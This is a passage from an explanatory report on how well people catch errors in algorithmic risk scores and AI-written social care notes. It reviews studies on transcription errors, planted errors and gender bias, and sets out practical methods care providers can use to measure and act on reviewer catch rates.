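These are probably the most encouraging results in the literature on human review, and they count against Green's conclusion that people are mostly unable to oversee algorithms. But the services studied gave their staff an unusually good chance to oversee them.

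### What has happened to these tools since

Allegheny replaced the first version of its tool in November 2018. The second version stopped using data on welfare payments and added birth records, and it was still in use when Cheng's paper came out in 2022. The override figures from the faulty period do not directly apply to the second version.

Some other places have dropped predictive tools, while others have expanded their use. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare (2023)* cites a survey that found 26 US states had considered such tools for child welfare by 2021. According to Cheng and colleagues, Los Angeles County and Illinois dropped commercial products after short trials because of high error rates and secrecy about how they worked. Los Angeles then began working with Allegheny's developers. Oregon dropped its tool in 2022. The Colorado county made its score available for all families when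 the trial ended.

New York City's child welfare agency has the most algorithms. It began with one predictive score in 2018 and now has six, according to Defector, a news site whose article strongly criticises the agency. The original score uses 279 variables, including the mother's age and the family's neighbourhood, and was trained on cases from 2013 and 2014 in which a child was severely harmed. The agency's own audit found "substantial variation across race/ethnic groups", which the agency attributes partly to real differences and partly to bias.

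The agency argues that public oversight is unnecessary because the algorithms only decide which cases staff review first. But it doesn't explain in detail in its yearly disclosures how caseworkers use the scores. A mistake in the order of the queue is also harder to correct than a mistake in a single score, because reviewers can't disagree with the score for a family whose case they never see.

*Reimagining AI in Social Work* (Wassall, Ashurst and colleagues, 2024) reports that 53 of England's 152 councils were using predictive tools in 2018. Hackney Council in London stopped using a commercial tool after a public backlash, saying that it hadn't produced the expected benefits. All 13 social work professionals whom Wassall and colleagues interviewed in 2023 opposed using algorithms for decisions, though most of the frontline staff among them had little experience of AI at work. Staff who hold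 this view may be more likely to reject a correct score than to accept a wrong one.

### Which conditions hold in a care home

| What helped staff correct the score | In child protection | In a care home |
|---|---|---|
| Information the tool lacked | The caller's account and the original records | Good for anything staff see every day; poor if the score uses hospital or council records they can't open |
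| A view formed first | In Allegheny, the call worker made her recommendation before running the tool | Unusual, because the score or alert normally comes first |
| A second person | A supervisor in Allegheny; a team of about five in Colorado | A senior carer or manager by day, but often one senior at night |
| Time | Deciding was the job itself, and about a quarter of Colorado discussions took 15 minutes or more | Checking competes with meals, washing and medicines |
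| Practice without the tool | Staff had learned to judge reports before it arrived | Common now, but less so each year as experienced staff leave |

Suppose a fault like Allegheny's made the care-planning software count Mrs Hale's falls as zero, so her falls score dropped from high to low. The care worker who found her by the bed on Monday would know at once the score was wrong. An agency worker on Saturday night might not, unless she opened the notes. A council officer using a list of scores to choose whom to visit would have no reason to look at Mrs Hale.

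Home care workers, who usually visit alone and briefly, are worse placed on most of these conditions.

A second person helps only if the rules leave both people free to disagree with the tool. In Allegheny, staff needed approval to close a report with a high score, and Fogliato and colleagues saw signs of automation bias in those cases. A care home that requires the manager's signature to set aside a high falls score should expect staff to accept more wrong scores. The rule may still be sensible where a missed danger would be much worse than an unnecessary precaution.

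Care home staff have one advantage over hotline staff because they see the same residents again the next day and can learn whether a score was accurate. If a woman with a low score for falls risk falls twice in a week, the home has reason to check the score or the records behind it, provided that somebody compares the score with the falls.

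## Do staff catch errors in AI-written notes and assessments?

Researchers could study Allegheny's wrong scores because they could work out what each score should have been. They can seldom do this for AI-written assessments, because the correct version depends on what the social worker and the person said to each other. Once the council deletes the recording, the AI's transcript may be the only detailed record of that conversation. Most of the evidence therefore comes from asking social workers what they noticed, or from measuring how much time the tools save. The closest direct test, in which researchers knew where the errors were, involved doctors.

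### The errors social workers remember

*Scribe and prejudice?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute's study of AI transcription in social work, published in February 2026, draws on 39 interviews, mostly with social workers, covering 17 councils in England and Scotland. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, described the findings in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, the transcript of a webinar on children's social care.

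One social worker found that the AI had added symptoms of suicidal ideation that nobody had mentioned in the conversation, and deleted the passage before the record reached the council's system. Others found misspelt names, the names of the wrong people, and remarks about pets or the weather in records that should have focused on parents' distressing arguments. One called the tool's language about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time rewriting it. CASCAIDr (2026), a community interest company concerned with people's legal rights to care, also lists misheard accents and dialects in its summary of the study.

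Review evidently stops some serious errors, and even the tools' keenest users had seen them. But most of these examples are easy to spot. A social worker who has just spent an hour with a man will probably remember whether he talked about suicide, but she may not remember whether he said he missed his tablets "now and then" or "most days". If the AI wrote the wrong one and she didn't notice, she couldn't report the error in an interview.

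Bruff said that none of the interviewees reported errors getting through in their own work, because they felt confident of catching them, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in colleagues' records. This is probably because people can see the errors a colleague has missed but not the ones they have missed themselves, though the institute may instead have interviewed unusually careful people. The programmers in Dissanayake's experiment were similarly confident about code with hidden defects.

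Working out what share of errors staff catch requires counting the errors they miss as well as those they correct. A social worker who corrects ten errors in a month has a catch rate of 100% if the drafts contained ten errors, but 25% if they contained 40. If she corrects 15 the next month, she may be checking more carefully, or the tool may be making more errors.

### From two minutes to several hours

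Some social workers told the institute that they spent two minutes looking for glaring errors before pasting the text into the council's system. Others checked it line by line and saved no time. CASCAIDr reports that some staff spent an hour on a careful check, while Parker (2026), the institute's associate director, says that some spent hours.

People use the tools in different ways, which probably explains part of this range. Some record a meeting and have the AI summarise it, some record it but write their own report, and some dictate their notes afterwards. Checking a tidied version of one's own dictation takes much less work than checking a summary of a long conversation.

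In a two-minute check, a social worker reading at a typical 240 words a minute can read about 480 words, or roughly a page of summary. People speak at about 150 words a minute, so the transcript of an hour's conversation is about 9,000 words long and takes nearly 40 minutes to read. She is therefore checking the summary against her memory of the conversation rather than against the transcript.

A social worker's memory of the meeting is a real safeguard against errors in the AI's summary, but it is less reliable if she checks the summary days later or after several similar visits. Many social workers said they felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to take notes. That is good for the people they are talking to, but it may leave the social workers with no record of their own to check the AI's version against.

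Bruff found very little consensus on what meaningful review involves. According to CASCAIDr, some practitioners and managers saw "loads and loads of risks", while others thought the main risk was forgetting to press record. Some councils banned the tools from statutory assessments, decisions about mental capacity and safeguarding work. Others allowed them in statutory work if the person consented and the social worker reviewed the output. But a two-minute read and an hour-long comparison would both meet that review requirement. Either would also fit the promise of a human check that reassured carers in the survey by Meers and colleagues.

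Parker accepts that nobody knows how much checking is enough or how well the present arrangement works. She wants councils to evaluate how well staff review the notes, and to let social workers use some of the time saved by AI to do that review. She points out that AI-written notes may still be as good as those of an overstretched social worker, or better. A fair evaluation would therefore also have to count the errors in notes that social workers write themselves.

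### What the pilots measured

According to Parker, 85 councils were using one transcription tool in 2025. News Anyway reports the government's figures from Swindon. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, gave his council's results at the CELCIS webinar. ITPro's *How Welsh councils are improving services with Microsoft Copilot* includes results from Rhondda Cynon Taf. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* covers research that Beam commissioned on its own transcription tool, Magic Notes.

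| Where | Time | Quality of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Swindon, adult social care | Assessment conversation: from 1.5 hours to 30 minutes. Write-up: from 4 hours to 1.5 hours | No figure |
| Dumfries and Galloway, adult protection team | Up to nine hours a week saved on average | Morgan describes records as more detailed and accurate |
| Rhondda Cynon Taf | Assessments almost four times faster | 86% of staff said the quality of their work had improved |
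| Magic Notes users | Staff said they spent less time on records | Staff found inaccuracies and assumptions, some of which took a long time to edit |

These results don't measure how many errors were in the drafts before review or in the records afterwards. The Welsh article also covers other council services, so the 86% may include staff who don't write care assessments.

The government's main figure for Swindon, a 63% cut in administrative time, almost exactly matches the fall in write-up time alone. The drop in conversation time, from 90 minutes to 30, is harder to interpret. Some of the missing hour was probably spent writing. Morgan said staff had put the time lost to manual recording at 30% to 40% of some complex meetings, but a 40% cut would still leave 54 minutes. The pilot may have included simpler cases, or people may have had less time to talk. If they ran out of time to mention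 a problem, a social worker couldn't find the omission by comparing the draft with the conversation.

If Swindon's savings are typical, councils have time for a proper check. Listening again to a 30-minute conversation would take a fifth of the two and a half hours saved on the write-up. A council could require this for assessments that decide how much support someone gets and still keep most of the saving. If Swindon's staff already do this within the remaining hour and a half, publishing that fact would strengthen the government's case for the tool.

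Dumfries and Galloway requires staff to edit every AI-written note and take ownership of it before copying it into the record system. Managers then check that records are personal to the child or family and don't look as though AI wrote them. The managers' check should catch generic wording, but a manager who wasn't at the meeting can't tell whether a convincing detail is true.

Removing the signs of AI could also make errors harder to find later, because a colleague or court would have less reason to question the text. The Ada Lovelace Institute instead recommends making AI-written care records easy to identify. A council could follow both pieces of advice by improving the wording and labelling the record as AI-assisted.

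Morgan apologetically compares the tool to "a Dictaphone and a typist". The comparison suits a word-for-word transcript but not a summary or a list of actions, because a typist doesn't decide what to leave out. His council trained 1,100 staff but made using the tool voluntary, and about 300 now use it regularly. People who choose to use it may save more time with it, or trust it more, than their colleagues would. The council plans to survey staff again after 12 months on how they spend their time, which will improve its evidence on workload but not on accuracy.

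Councils understandably measure time. Many bought the tools because they were short of staff and money, and hours are easier to count than errors. CASCAIDr reports that some also asked about staff wellbeing or the quality of records, but seldom linked the answers to what happened to people receiving care. Bruff said a few councils with more resources had carried out thorough evaluations, some involving people with experience of care. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* quotes the institute as describing councils' approaches to ethics and evaluation overall as "limited and light-touch".

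Social Work England, the regulator for social workers, commissioned a broader literature review from the Open University. It covered 119 articles and 44 other publications on AI in social work, health and social care, according to the regulator's *The emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work*. *Emerging use of AI in social work education and practice* (2025) warns that AI may struggle with decisions that depend on context, and raises the problem of who is responsible for them. The review aimed to explain what AI means for social work practice and education, so it is a better guide to the concerns than to how often social workers catch errors.

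### Planted errors in doctors' messages

The experiment by Biro and colleagues comes closest to a direct test of whether staff catch AI errors. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 sites around Baltimore and Washington edited AI-drafted replies to patients. According to PCMED Project, the researchers judged whether each doctor's edits had removed an error planted in the draft before the reply was "sent".

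Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) also reports that 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts were sent without edits. If that range describes the four flawed drafts, seven to nine doctors sent each one unchanged. The last row of the table is calculated by subtraction.

| What doctors did with a flawed draft | Doctors out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Dealt with the error adequately | 5 to 7 |
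| Sent the draft unchanged | 7 to 9 |
| Edited the draft but did not deal with the error adequately | About 4 to 8 |

The last group shows that an edit does not prove that someone checked the text carefully. A doctor can soften the tone of a reply and still leave the wrong advice in it. Similarly, a social worker could spend ten minutes improving the style of an assessment without noticing that it gives the wrong reason for a fall.

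The doctors' opinions of the tool were also a poor guide to its safety. Three-quarters found the drafts safe, and 80% agreed the drafts reduced their mental workload.

With only 20 doctors, the catch rate is imprecise. If six of the 20 correct an error, the true rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 54%. Four of the 18 drafts contained an error, probably a higher share than staff would see with a good product. People tend to miss rare errors more often, so doctors might do worse in everyday work. They might also do better, because the patients would be real and the doctors would have to answer for the advice.

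Dartmouth College's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a much larger study of AI-drafted replies, based on 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors. The researchers built software to compare AI replies with real ones. This comparison can show how far a draft is from what a doctor would write, but not whether a busy doctor would notice the difference.

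AI scribes, which turn a medical consultation into a note, are more like the tools that social workers use. Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports on an audit of scribes that the Canadian province had recommended to doctors. Auditors reviewed tests with two simulated consultations and found that the products regularly produced incorrect, incomplete or invented information. OECD's *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026) reports that a government official disputed how serious the problem was. The tests covered the products' notes and not staff review of them, so they indicate how much a reviewer would have to correct but don't show how well reviewers catch errors.

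Review seems to remove some types of error better than others. It removed most of the clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes but only modestly lowered the omission rate in Bedi's AI summaries. Social workers' transcription tools can make both kinds of mistake, so staff who correct garbled names won't necessarily catch omissions.

### Patterns that no single review can reveal

A reviewer could check every line of a summary and still miss a bias that appears only across many summaries. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested whether AI describes women's needs differently from men's. It used short descriptions of older people's needs that social workers at a London council wrote between 2010 and 2020.

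Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, proceeded in five steps:

1. Keep portraits of 200 to 500 words that would make sense about either a man or a woman. This excluded texts that mentioned a mastectomy, for example.
2. Use Meta's language model Llama 3 to correct the spelling and then write a second version with the gender changed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith".
3. Discard pairs in which the two versions differed in the number of sentences or the number of words in each, apart from words such as "man" and "woman". This left 617 pairs.
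4. Have four AI models summarise both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries.
5. Compare how positive the summaries were, which subjects they included and which words they used.

The test uses an idea called *counterfactual fairness*. A system is fair to someone in this sense if changing only their gender would not change its output. If *A* is the person's gender, *X* is everything else about them and Ŷ(*a*) is the output when their gender is given as *a*, the condition is:

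P(Ŷ(*a*) = *y* | *A* = *a*, *X* = *x*) = P(Ŷ(*a*′) = *y* | *A* = *a*, *X* = *x*)

In other words, every possible output *y* must be as likely with the person's actual gender, *a*, as with the other gender, *a*′. This test works well when the output is a single number, such as an insurance premium. Summaries can differ in many harmless ways, so Rickman compared their tone, subjects and words instead.

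| Model | Year | Differences between the male and female versions |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's BART and Google's T5 | 2019 | Some |
| Meta's Llama 3 | 2024 | None that were statistically significant |
| Google's Gemma | 2024 | The largest of the four |

Gemma's summaries of men were more negative, gave more attention to physical and mental health, and described problems more directly. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025) reports that Gemma used the words "disabled", "unable" and "complex" more for men. Councils allocate care according to need, so a woman whose summary makes her sound as though she is coping could get less help. Rickman measured the wording and not the decisions that followed, so the study doesn't show that any woman got less help.

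A reviewer would struggle to see the bias, as an invented example shows. Suppose a record describes someone who has dementia, can't wash without help and likes to chat with a neighbour. The summary for a man reads, "He has dementia and is unable to wash himself." The summary for a woman reads, "She needs some help with washing and enjoys her neighbour's company."

The same record supports both the woman's summary and the man's. A careful social worker might notice that the woman's summary leaves out her dementia, and add it. But the social worker wouldn't know that the tool would have written "unable" about a man with the same record, because they never see that version.

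She would also have trouble noticing the pattern across her own caseload. Suppose a tool leaves out 20% of women's health needs and 15% of men's. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, she would have to check about 900 needs for each gender against the original records. Rickman could isolate the effect of gender because each pair of texts was otherwise the same.

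The results apply to four models and one council's records. The Llama 3 and Gemma versions were small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, and the models in today's products may behave differently. Llama 3 and Gemma came out in the same year and were similar in size, yet only one showed the bias, so a council can't assume that a tool is fair because a similar one passed the test.

Staff may also miss patterns in transcription errors. Bruff mentioned academic evidence that the tools can perform worse for people who have some accents or speech impediments, or whose first language isn't English. A social worker who corrects one person's transcript may not realise that the tool has the same difficulty with others who speak similarly.

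Even if reviewers checked every transcript equally carefully, people whose transcripts start with more errors would still end up with worse records. If reviewers catch 70% of the errors in every transcript, one that starts with ten errors will have three left on average, and one that starts with two will have 0.6.

### Care homes and home care

There is much less evidence about the staff who do most of the daily care. The Ada Lovelace Institute studied councils, Biro tested doctors, and Rickman tested software on council records. None of them tested whether care workers would catch a known error in an AI-written visit note or care plan. The Department of Health and Social Care is funding work to identify new AI uses and risks in adult social care. Lacey's briefing supports this work, which is intended to inform future guidance.

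How far the existing studies carry over depends on what a care worker has to check.

| Task | Closest evidence | What may make errors easier to catch | What may make them harder to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A home care worker checks a draft note of the visit she has just made | Social workers who check notes of their own meetings | The note is short and she remembers the visit | She reads it on a phone and is due at the next house |
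| A senior carer checks a care plan that AI drafted from a month of notes | Biro's doctors | She knows the resident | The source is far longer than a patient's message, and many people wrote it |
| A manager checks an assessment that AI drafted from a new resident's hospital papers | Biro's doctors | She can read it at a desk, with the papers beside her | She doesn't know the resident, so she can't spot an error in the papers themselves |

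Biro's catch rate of 25% to 35% is therefore a poor estimate for any of these tasks. A home care worker will probably do much better if the note says she gave a man his lunch when he had refused it. The manager could easily do worse if a summary of a 60-page hospital file leaves out one line about swallowing.

In care homes, later readers give some protection against errors. The institute's interviewees noticed errors in colleagues' records, and the next shift both reads the notes and sees the resident. In home care, the next worker to visit may never have met the person. In either setting, staff may act on an error before anyone notices it.

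An uncorrected error in the record can also affect later AI drafts. Suppose Tuesday's AI-written note says a resident "walked to lunch without help" when two people had supported the resident, and the care worker reviewing the note misses the mistake. On Friday, the software uses that note to propose less help with walking. A senior carer who carefully compares the proposal with the notes will find that they agree, so the check will not catch the error.

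## How a provider can measure its own review

If a home's staff wrongly accept "walked to lunch without help" into the record, the software won't show the mistake. It can easily show the *acceptance rate*, the share of all suggestions that reviewers accept. A rate slightly below 100% is not a sign that staff are checking, although managers may take it as one.

### Why the acceptance rate reveals so little

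The acceptance rate depends on how many suggestions are wrong (*e*), the catch rate (*s*) and the *false rejection rate* (*f*), which is the share of correct suggestions that reviewers reject:

acceptance rate = (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *e*(1 − *s*)

Here (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) is the share of suggestions that are correct and accepted, and *e*(1 − *s*) is the share that are wrong and accepted. For simplicity, the formula ignores correct suggestions that reviewers escalate or needlessly rewrite.

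Suppose the software makes 200 suggestions and 10 are wrong. A careful reviewer who rejects exactly those 10 has the same 5% rejection rate as a careless one who rejects 10 at random without reading any.

| Average result for 200 suggestions | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and rejected | 10 | 0.5 |
| Wrong and accepted | 0 | 9.5 |
| Correct and rejected | 0 | 9.5 |
| Correct and accepted | 190 | 180.5 |
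| Acceptance rate | 95% | 95% |

A change in the acceptance rate is just as hard to interpret. If it rises from 95% to 98%, the tool's error rate may have dropped from 5% to 2% while reviewers still catch every error. Or the tool's error rate may still be 5%, and reviewers may now catch only 40% of its errors.

The acceptance rate is more useful when the provider also has a separate estimate of how often the tool is wrong. If 5% of suggestions are wrong and a reviewer accepts 98% of all suggestions, then at least 3% of all suggestions were wrong and she accepted them. This share matters most to residents. It equals *e*(1 − *s*), where *e* is the share of suggestions that are wrong and *s* is the share of those that the reviewer catches.

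VODG, which represents charities that support disabled people, advises care providers to monitor accuracy, bias and errors. Contributors to Lacey's briefing asked for more consistent ways of measuring accuracy. Four methods from airports, hospitals and disease research could help providers estimate how many errors reviewers miss.

### Seeded errors

A *seeded error* is a known mistake planted in test material to see whether reviewers find it. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which the X-ray system adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. When a screener reports a suspicious item, the screen immediately shows whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added picture.

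In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners' scores predicted how well they did in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. An earlier study found this link in only one of two datasets.

Each screener needed about 100 tests for a reasonably reliable score (0.7), and only if the tests were hard enough that screeners missed more than 10% of the items. At a reliability of 0.7, about 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflects real differences and the rest is chance. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score has consequences for an individual. By the formula they use, reaching 0.9 would take nearly 390 tests.

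A care provider could run a smaller test in a training copy of its software:

1. Copy some old drafts with their source notes, and change the details so that nobody could recognise the residents.
2. Check that the drafts are correct, then plant one error in about a third of them. Include omissions and mix-ups between people as well as false statements.
3. Ask reviewers to deal with the drafts on their usual phones during a normal shift.
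4. Count a catch only if the reviewer dealt with the planted error. Biro's doctors edited some flawed drafts and left the mistake in.
5. Count the correct drafts that reviewers rejected, because someone who rejects everything will catch every error.

Preparing drafts with planted errors might take an afternoon, and a reviewer then needs a few minutes for each one. A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often reviewers miss errors. If they catch all 30 planted errors, their true miss rate could still be about 10%, because reviewers who miss one error in ten would catch all 30 about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). Ruling out a miss rate above 1% would take about 300 planted errors.

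Seeded errors must never reach live care. An airport can add the image of a knife to the scan of a real bag because the image disappears as soon as the screener responds. But a care worker might see a planted "walks alone" on her phone and act on it before anyone withdrew it. The software might also copy the error into later drafts, and the provider would have knowingly falsified a record that the law requires to be accurate.

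Keeping the test separate makes it less realistic. Staff know they are taking a test, and errors are more common in it than in everyday work, so reviewers will probably do better than they usually do. The planted errors may also look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 test images, and about a third of the images seemed unrealistic in some way. Some showed a gun on top of a small purse, where nobody would try to hide it. The best errors to plant are therefore real ones that the provider has found in its own drafts.

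### Re-checking accepted suggestions

A provider can also have an experienced reviewer recheck a random sample of accepted suggestions. The reviewer should not have checked them the first time, and needs to compare them with the source notes and visit some of the residents. The reviewer also needs to look at the rejected suggestions to find out how many were wrong.

In a hypothetical example, reviewers accept 190 of 200 suggestions in a month and reject 10, eight of which were wrong. An expert re-checks 40 of the accepted suggestions and finds errors in two, or 5%. If the other accepted suggestions are similar, about 9.5 errors got through. Reviewers therefore caught eight errors out of about 17.5, or 46%. But with only 40 suggestions re-checked, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 87%. At five minutes each, those 40 checks would take more than three hours.

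Hospital researchers use the same approach to find patients harmed by their care. *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events* combined eight studies covering 74,485 patient records. Trained nurses screened the records for warning signs, such as an unplanned readmission, and doctors examined only the records the nurses had flagged. A care home could check most closely the suggestions about residents who later fell, lost weight or went into hospital. The manager should count these suggestions separately from the random sample, or the error rate will look too high.

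An expert's verdict can also be wrong. *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?* compared two established methods on the same 350 hospital records. One flagged 111 for a doctor to examine and the other 132. Some researchers measure this kind of disagreement by having a share of the records reviewed twice. *Two-epoch cross-sectional case record review protocol comparing quality of care* describes a plan to do this for 800 of 4,000 records from 20 hospital trusts.

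Experts may also be reluctant to find fault with their colleagues. In *Adverse events in prehospital emergency care*, ambulance staff reviewed their own organisation's records, and the researchers worried that these reviewers might play down harm. Two other ambulance nurses therefore reviewed 10% of the records again. A registered manager who re-checks her own senior carers' work is in a similar position, and could swap samples with a manager at another home run by the same provider.

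### Two independent reviewers

UK breast screening normally uses two readers for each mammogram so that one can catch what the other misses. When two people check the same material separately, the overlap between their findings also gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. The calculation is called *capture-recapture* because ecologists use it to estimate animal numbers by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a later catch.

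Suppose Ana and Ben check the same batch of AI drafts without talking to each other. Ana finds 12 errors and Ben finds 10, of which eight are the same. Ben found eight of Ana's 12, or two-thirds. If he also found two-thirds of all the errors, there must be 15 in total:

12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15

Ana and Ben found 14 different errors between them, so they probably missed about one. Ana's estimated catch rate is 80% and Ben's is 67%. Chapman's version of the formula, which suits small numbers better, gives almost the same total: (13 × 11) ÷ 9 − 1 = 14.9. *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury* used that version to estimate how many patients at a French university hospital had suffered kidney damage from medicines. Its two sources, an administrative database and a national register of side effects, were both incomplete.

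The method assumes that one reviewer is equally likely to find an error whether or not the other found it. In practice, both reviewers tend to find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate of total errors too low. Suppose the drafts also leave out 10 facts that staff recorded only in the medicines software, which neither Ana nor Ben can open. The true total is then 25, but the estimate is still 15, so Ana's catch rate is 48% instead of the estimated 80%.

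The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum. It will be closer to the truth if the two reviewers know different things, for example if one is a care worker who helps the resident every day and the other is a nurse who understands the resident's medicines.

False findings have the opposite effect. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that if one of the two sources includes cases that aren't real, the estimated total will be too high. If five of the 15 errors Ben reported were actually correct statements, the calculation would give 22.5. Ana and Ben should go through their findings together before anyone calculates the total.

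If two people each check 30 drafts at three minutes a draft, the work takes three hours in total, plus time to compare their results. The 30 drafts may contain only a few errors. A large provider could run this check once or twice a year.

### Tracing incidents back to the suggestion

A manager can also start with something that went wrong, such as a fall, choking episode, medicines error or complaint. She finds the instruction staff were following and checks the log to see whether it came from an AI suggestion. A reviewer may have accepted a wrong suggestion or rejected a correct one. The software may have made no suggestion when it should have, or may have had nothing to do with the incident.

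The software suggested nothing after Mrs Hale's first fall, and she fell again. Re-checking accepted suggestions would not have revealed the missing suggestion.

With a good log, each incident might take 15 or 20 minutes to trace. Tracing incidents finds the errors that did the most harm, but it can't produce a catch rate, because most errors cause no harm, or cause harm that nobody connects with them. A manager who knows that a resident fell may also think the warning signs were more obvious than they were at the time.

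Incident records are often incomplete as well. *Trust but verify* studied complications of circumcision in a large programme in Zimbabwe. Complication rates were higher when a second person observed the work than in routine reports, which suggested about 3,000 complications could have gone unrecorded at six sites over three years. Only one site had forms that all agreed with each other, and it had reported no complications in the three months the researchers examined.

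*To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, a Dutch hospital study, describes some of the ways incidents can be missed. Patients might complain after the study had ended, and some doctors' reports of poor outcomes were only on notepads. A care home should therefore check handover notes and late complaints as well as its incident forms.

### Feeding the results back

Rejection reasons are the easiest feedback to send to the supplier, but they cover only the errors reviewers caught. If the supplier assumes every accepted suggestion was right, it may train the tool to repeat the mistakes staff miss. The provider should therefore also send the errors it found through re-checking and incidents. Each report should include the wording of the suggestion, the source entries and the software version, with personal details removed. The contract should set a deadline for the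 supplier to reply.

A provider can make some changes itself. If re-checking shows that most errors are in suggestions about mobility, the manager can require a full check for those and a lighter one for activity notes. If staff keep dismissing alerts from one bedroom, she can change the alert threshold, but she should then compare false alarms and missed falls before and after.

An update can make earlier results out of date. Murray advises suppliers to test each new feature on real cases that experts have reviewed, to set pass marks for release, and to make it easy to go back to the previous version. Providers also need their own test cases, because the supplier's may not include anyone like their residents. Tennison (2026) writes in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* that public bodies often find language models hard to test because they lack examples of questions answered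 well.

A provider could build a small test set from suggestions it has already re-checked. For each of 30 sets of notes, it would list the facts a good draft must include, then run the same notes through the software after every update. It should look at individual cases as well as the total, since a new version that still gets 28 out of 30 right may have fixed two old errors and introduced two new ones. The staff test also needs fresh examples, because reviewers who spot the old version's mistakes well may not notice the new one's.

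To test an update, the provider has to know about it. Bossola, a software company's technology chief, warns in the opinion article *When AI gets it wrong* that AI can arrive in an update to software an organisation already uses.

CQC expects AI to give accurate results for different groups of people, so providers could compare error rates for residents with and without dementia, for new and long-standing residents, or by first language. Contributors to Lacey's briefing also wanted accuracy checks to cover disrespectful language, so a draft that describes a frightened man as "non-compliant" could count as an error. A single home will rarely have enough data to compare groups, but a large provider can combine results from all its homes, and a supplier can run paired tests like Rickman's.

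### When to switch the tool off

The provider should decide in advance what level of error would make it stop using a tool, because staff and managers who have relied on it for months will have good reasons to keep it. It could, for example, switch off a function if re-checking finds three or more serious errors in 40 accepted suggestions, where "serious" means that someone might have been injured if staff had followed the suggestion.

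| True share of accepted suggestions with a serious error | Chance of finding three or more in a sample of 40 |
|---|---|
| 2% | 5% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 10% | 78% |

The rule would seldom stop a fairly safe tool by chance, but it could easily miss a 5% error rate in any one sample. A provider that considers 5% unacceptable needs a larger sample or a stricter rule. Some errors should be enough to stop use even if they happen only once. If a reviewer accepts "ordinary food" for a woman who could choke on it, the home should stop using AI for suggestions about eating and drinking that same day, and not resume until it understands what happened.

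The limit for less serious errors shouldn't be zero. To set it, the provider could re-check 40 notes that staff wrote themselves and use the error rate in those notes as a comparison.

Bossola advises organisations to find out how to switch off an AI feature while keeping essential work running, and what support the supplier offers outside office hours. Without AI draft notes, staff would have to type more. But before switching off a fall detector, a care home would need to bring back its night rounds, because otherwise someone who fell could be left on the floor all night.

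### A version for one care home

A single home could do the most useful parts in just under two hours a month.

| Task | What staff do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Re-check | Someone who didn't review them takes ten accepted suggestions at random, compares them with the notes and goes to see two of the residents | 50 minutes |
| Test | Two reviewers each check six training drafts, two of which contain a planted error, and then see the answers | 30 minutes in total |
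| Trace | The manager looks into the most serious incident since last month | 20 minutes |
| Act | She sends the errors to the supplier, updates the running totals and checks the switch-off rule | 15 minutes |

Ten suggestions are far too few to judge the tool each month, but after four months the home will have the 40 it needs for the switch-off rule. After a year it will have 120. If none of those 120 contained an error, the true share of accepted suggestions with errors would probably be below 2.5%.

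The tests would include 48 planted errors a year. If staff caught 36 of them, the home's catch rate on that material would be 75%, with a plausible range of about 60% to 86%. The home could reasonably use this estimate to decide whether to give staff more training or more time.

Planted errors aren't a basis for judging individual reviewers. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their test scores, but in a home with eight reviewers, each would face only six planted errors a year and would need more than 16 years to reach the 100 tests that airport screeners needed for a reasonably reliable score. Staff should know that the tests happen and that nobody will use the results against them, or they may start rejecting good suggestions to be safe.

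A home care agency can follow the same plan, but its manager can't walk down a corridor to see whether a note is right. She could phone the person instead, or ask the next care worker who visits to check one detail, such as whether the walking frame is still by the bed.
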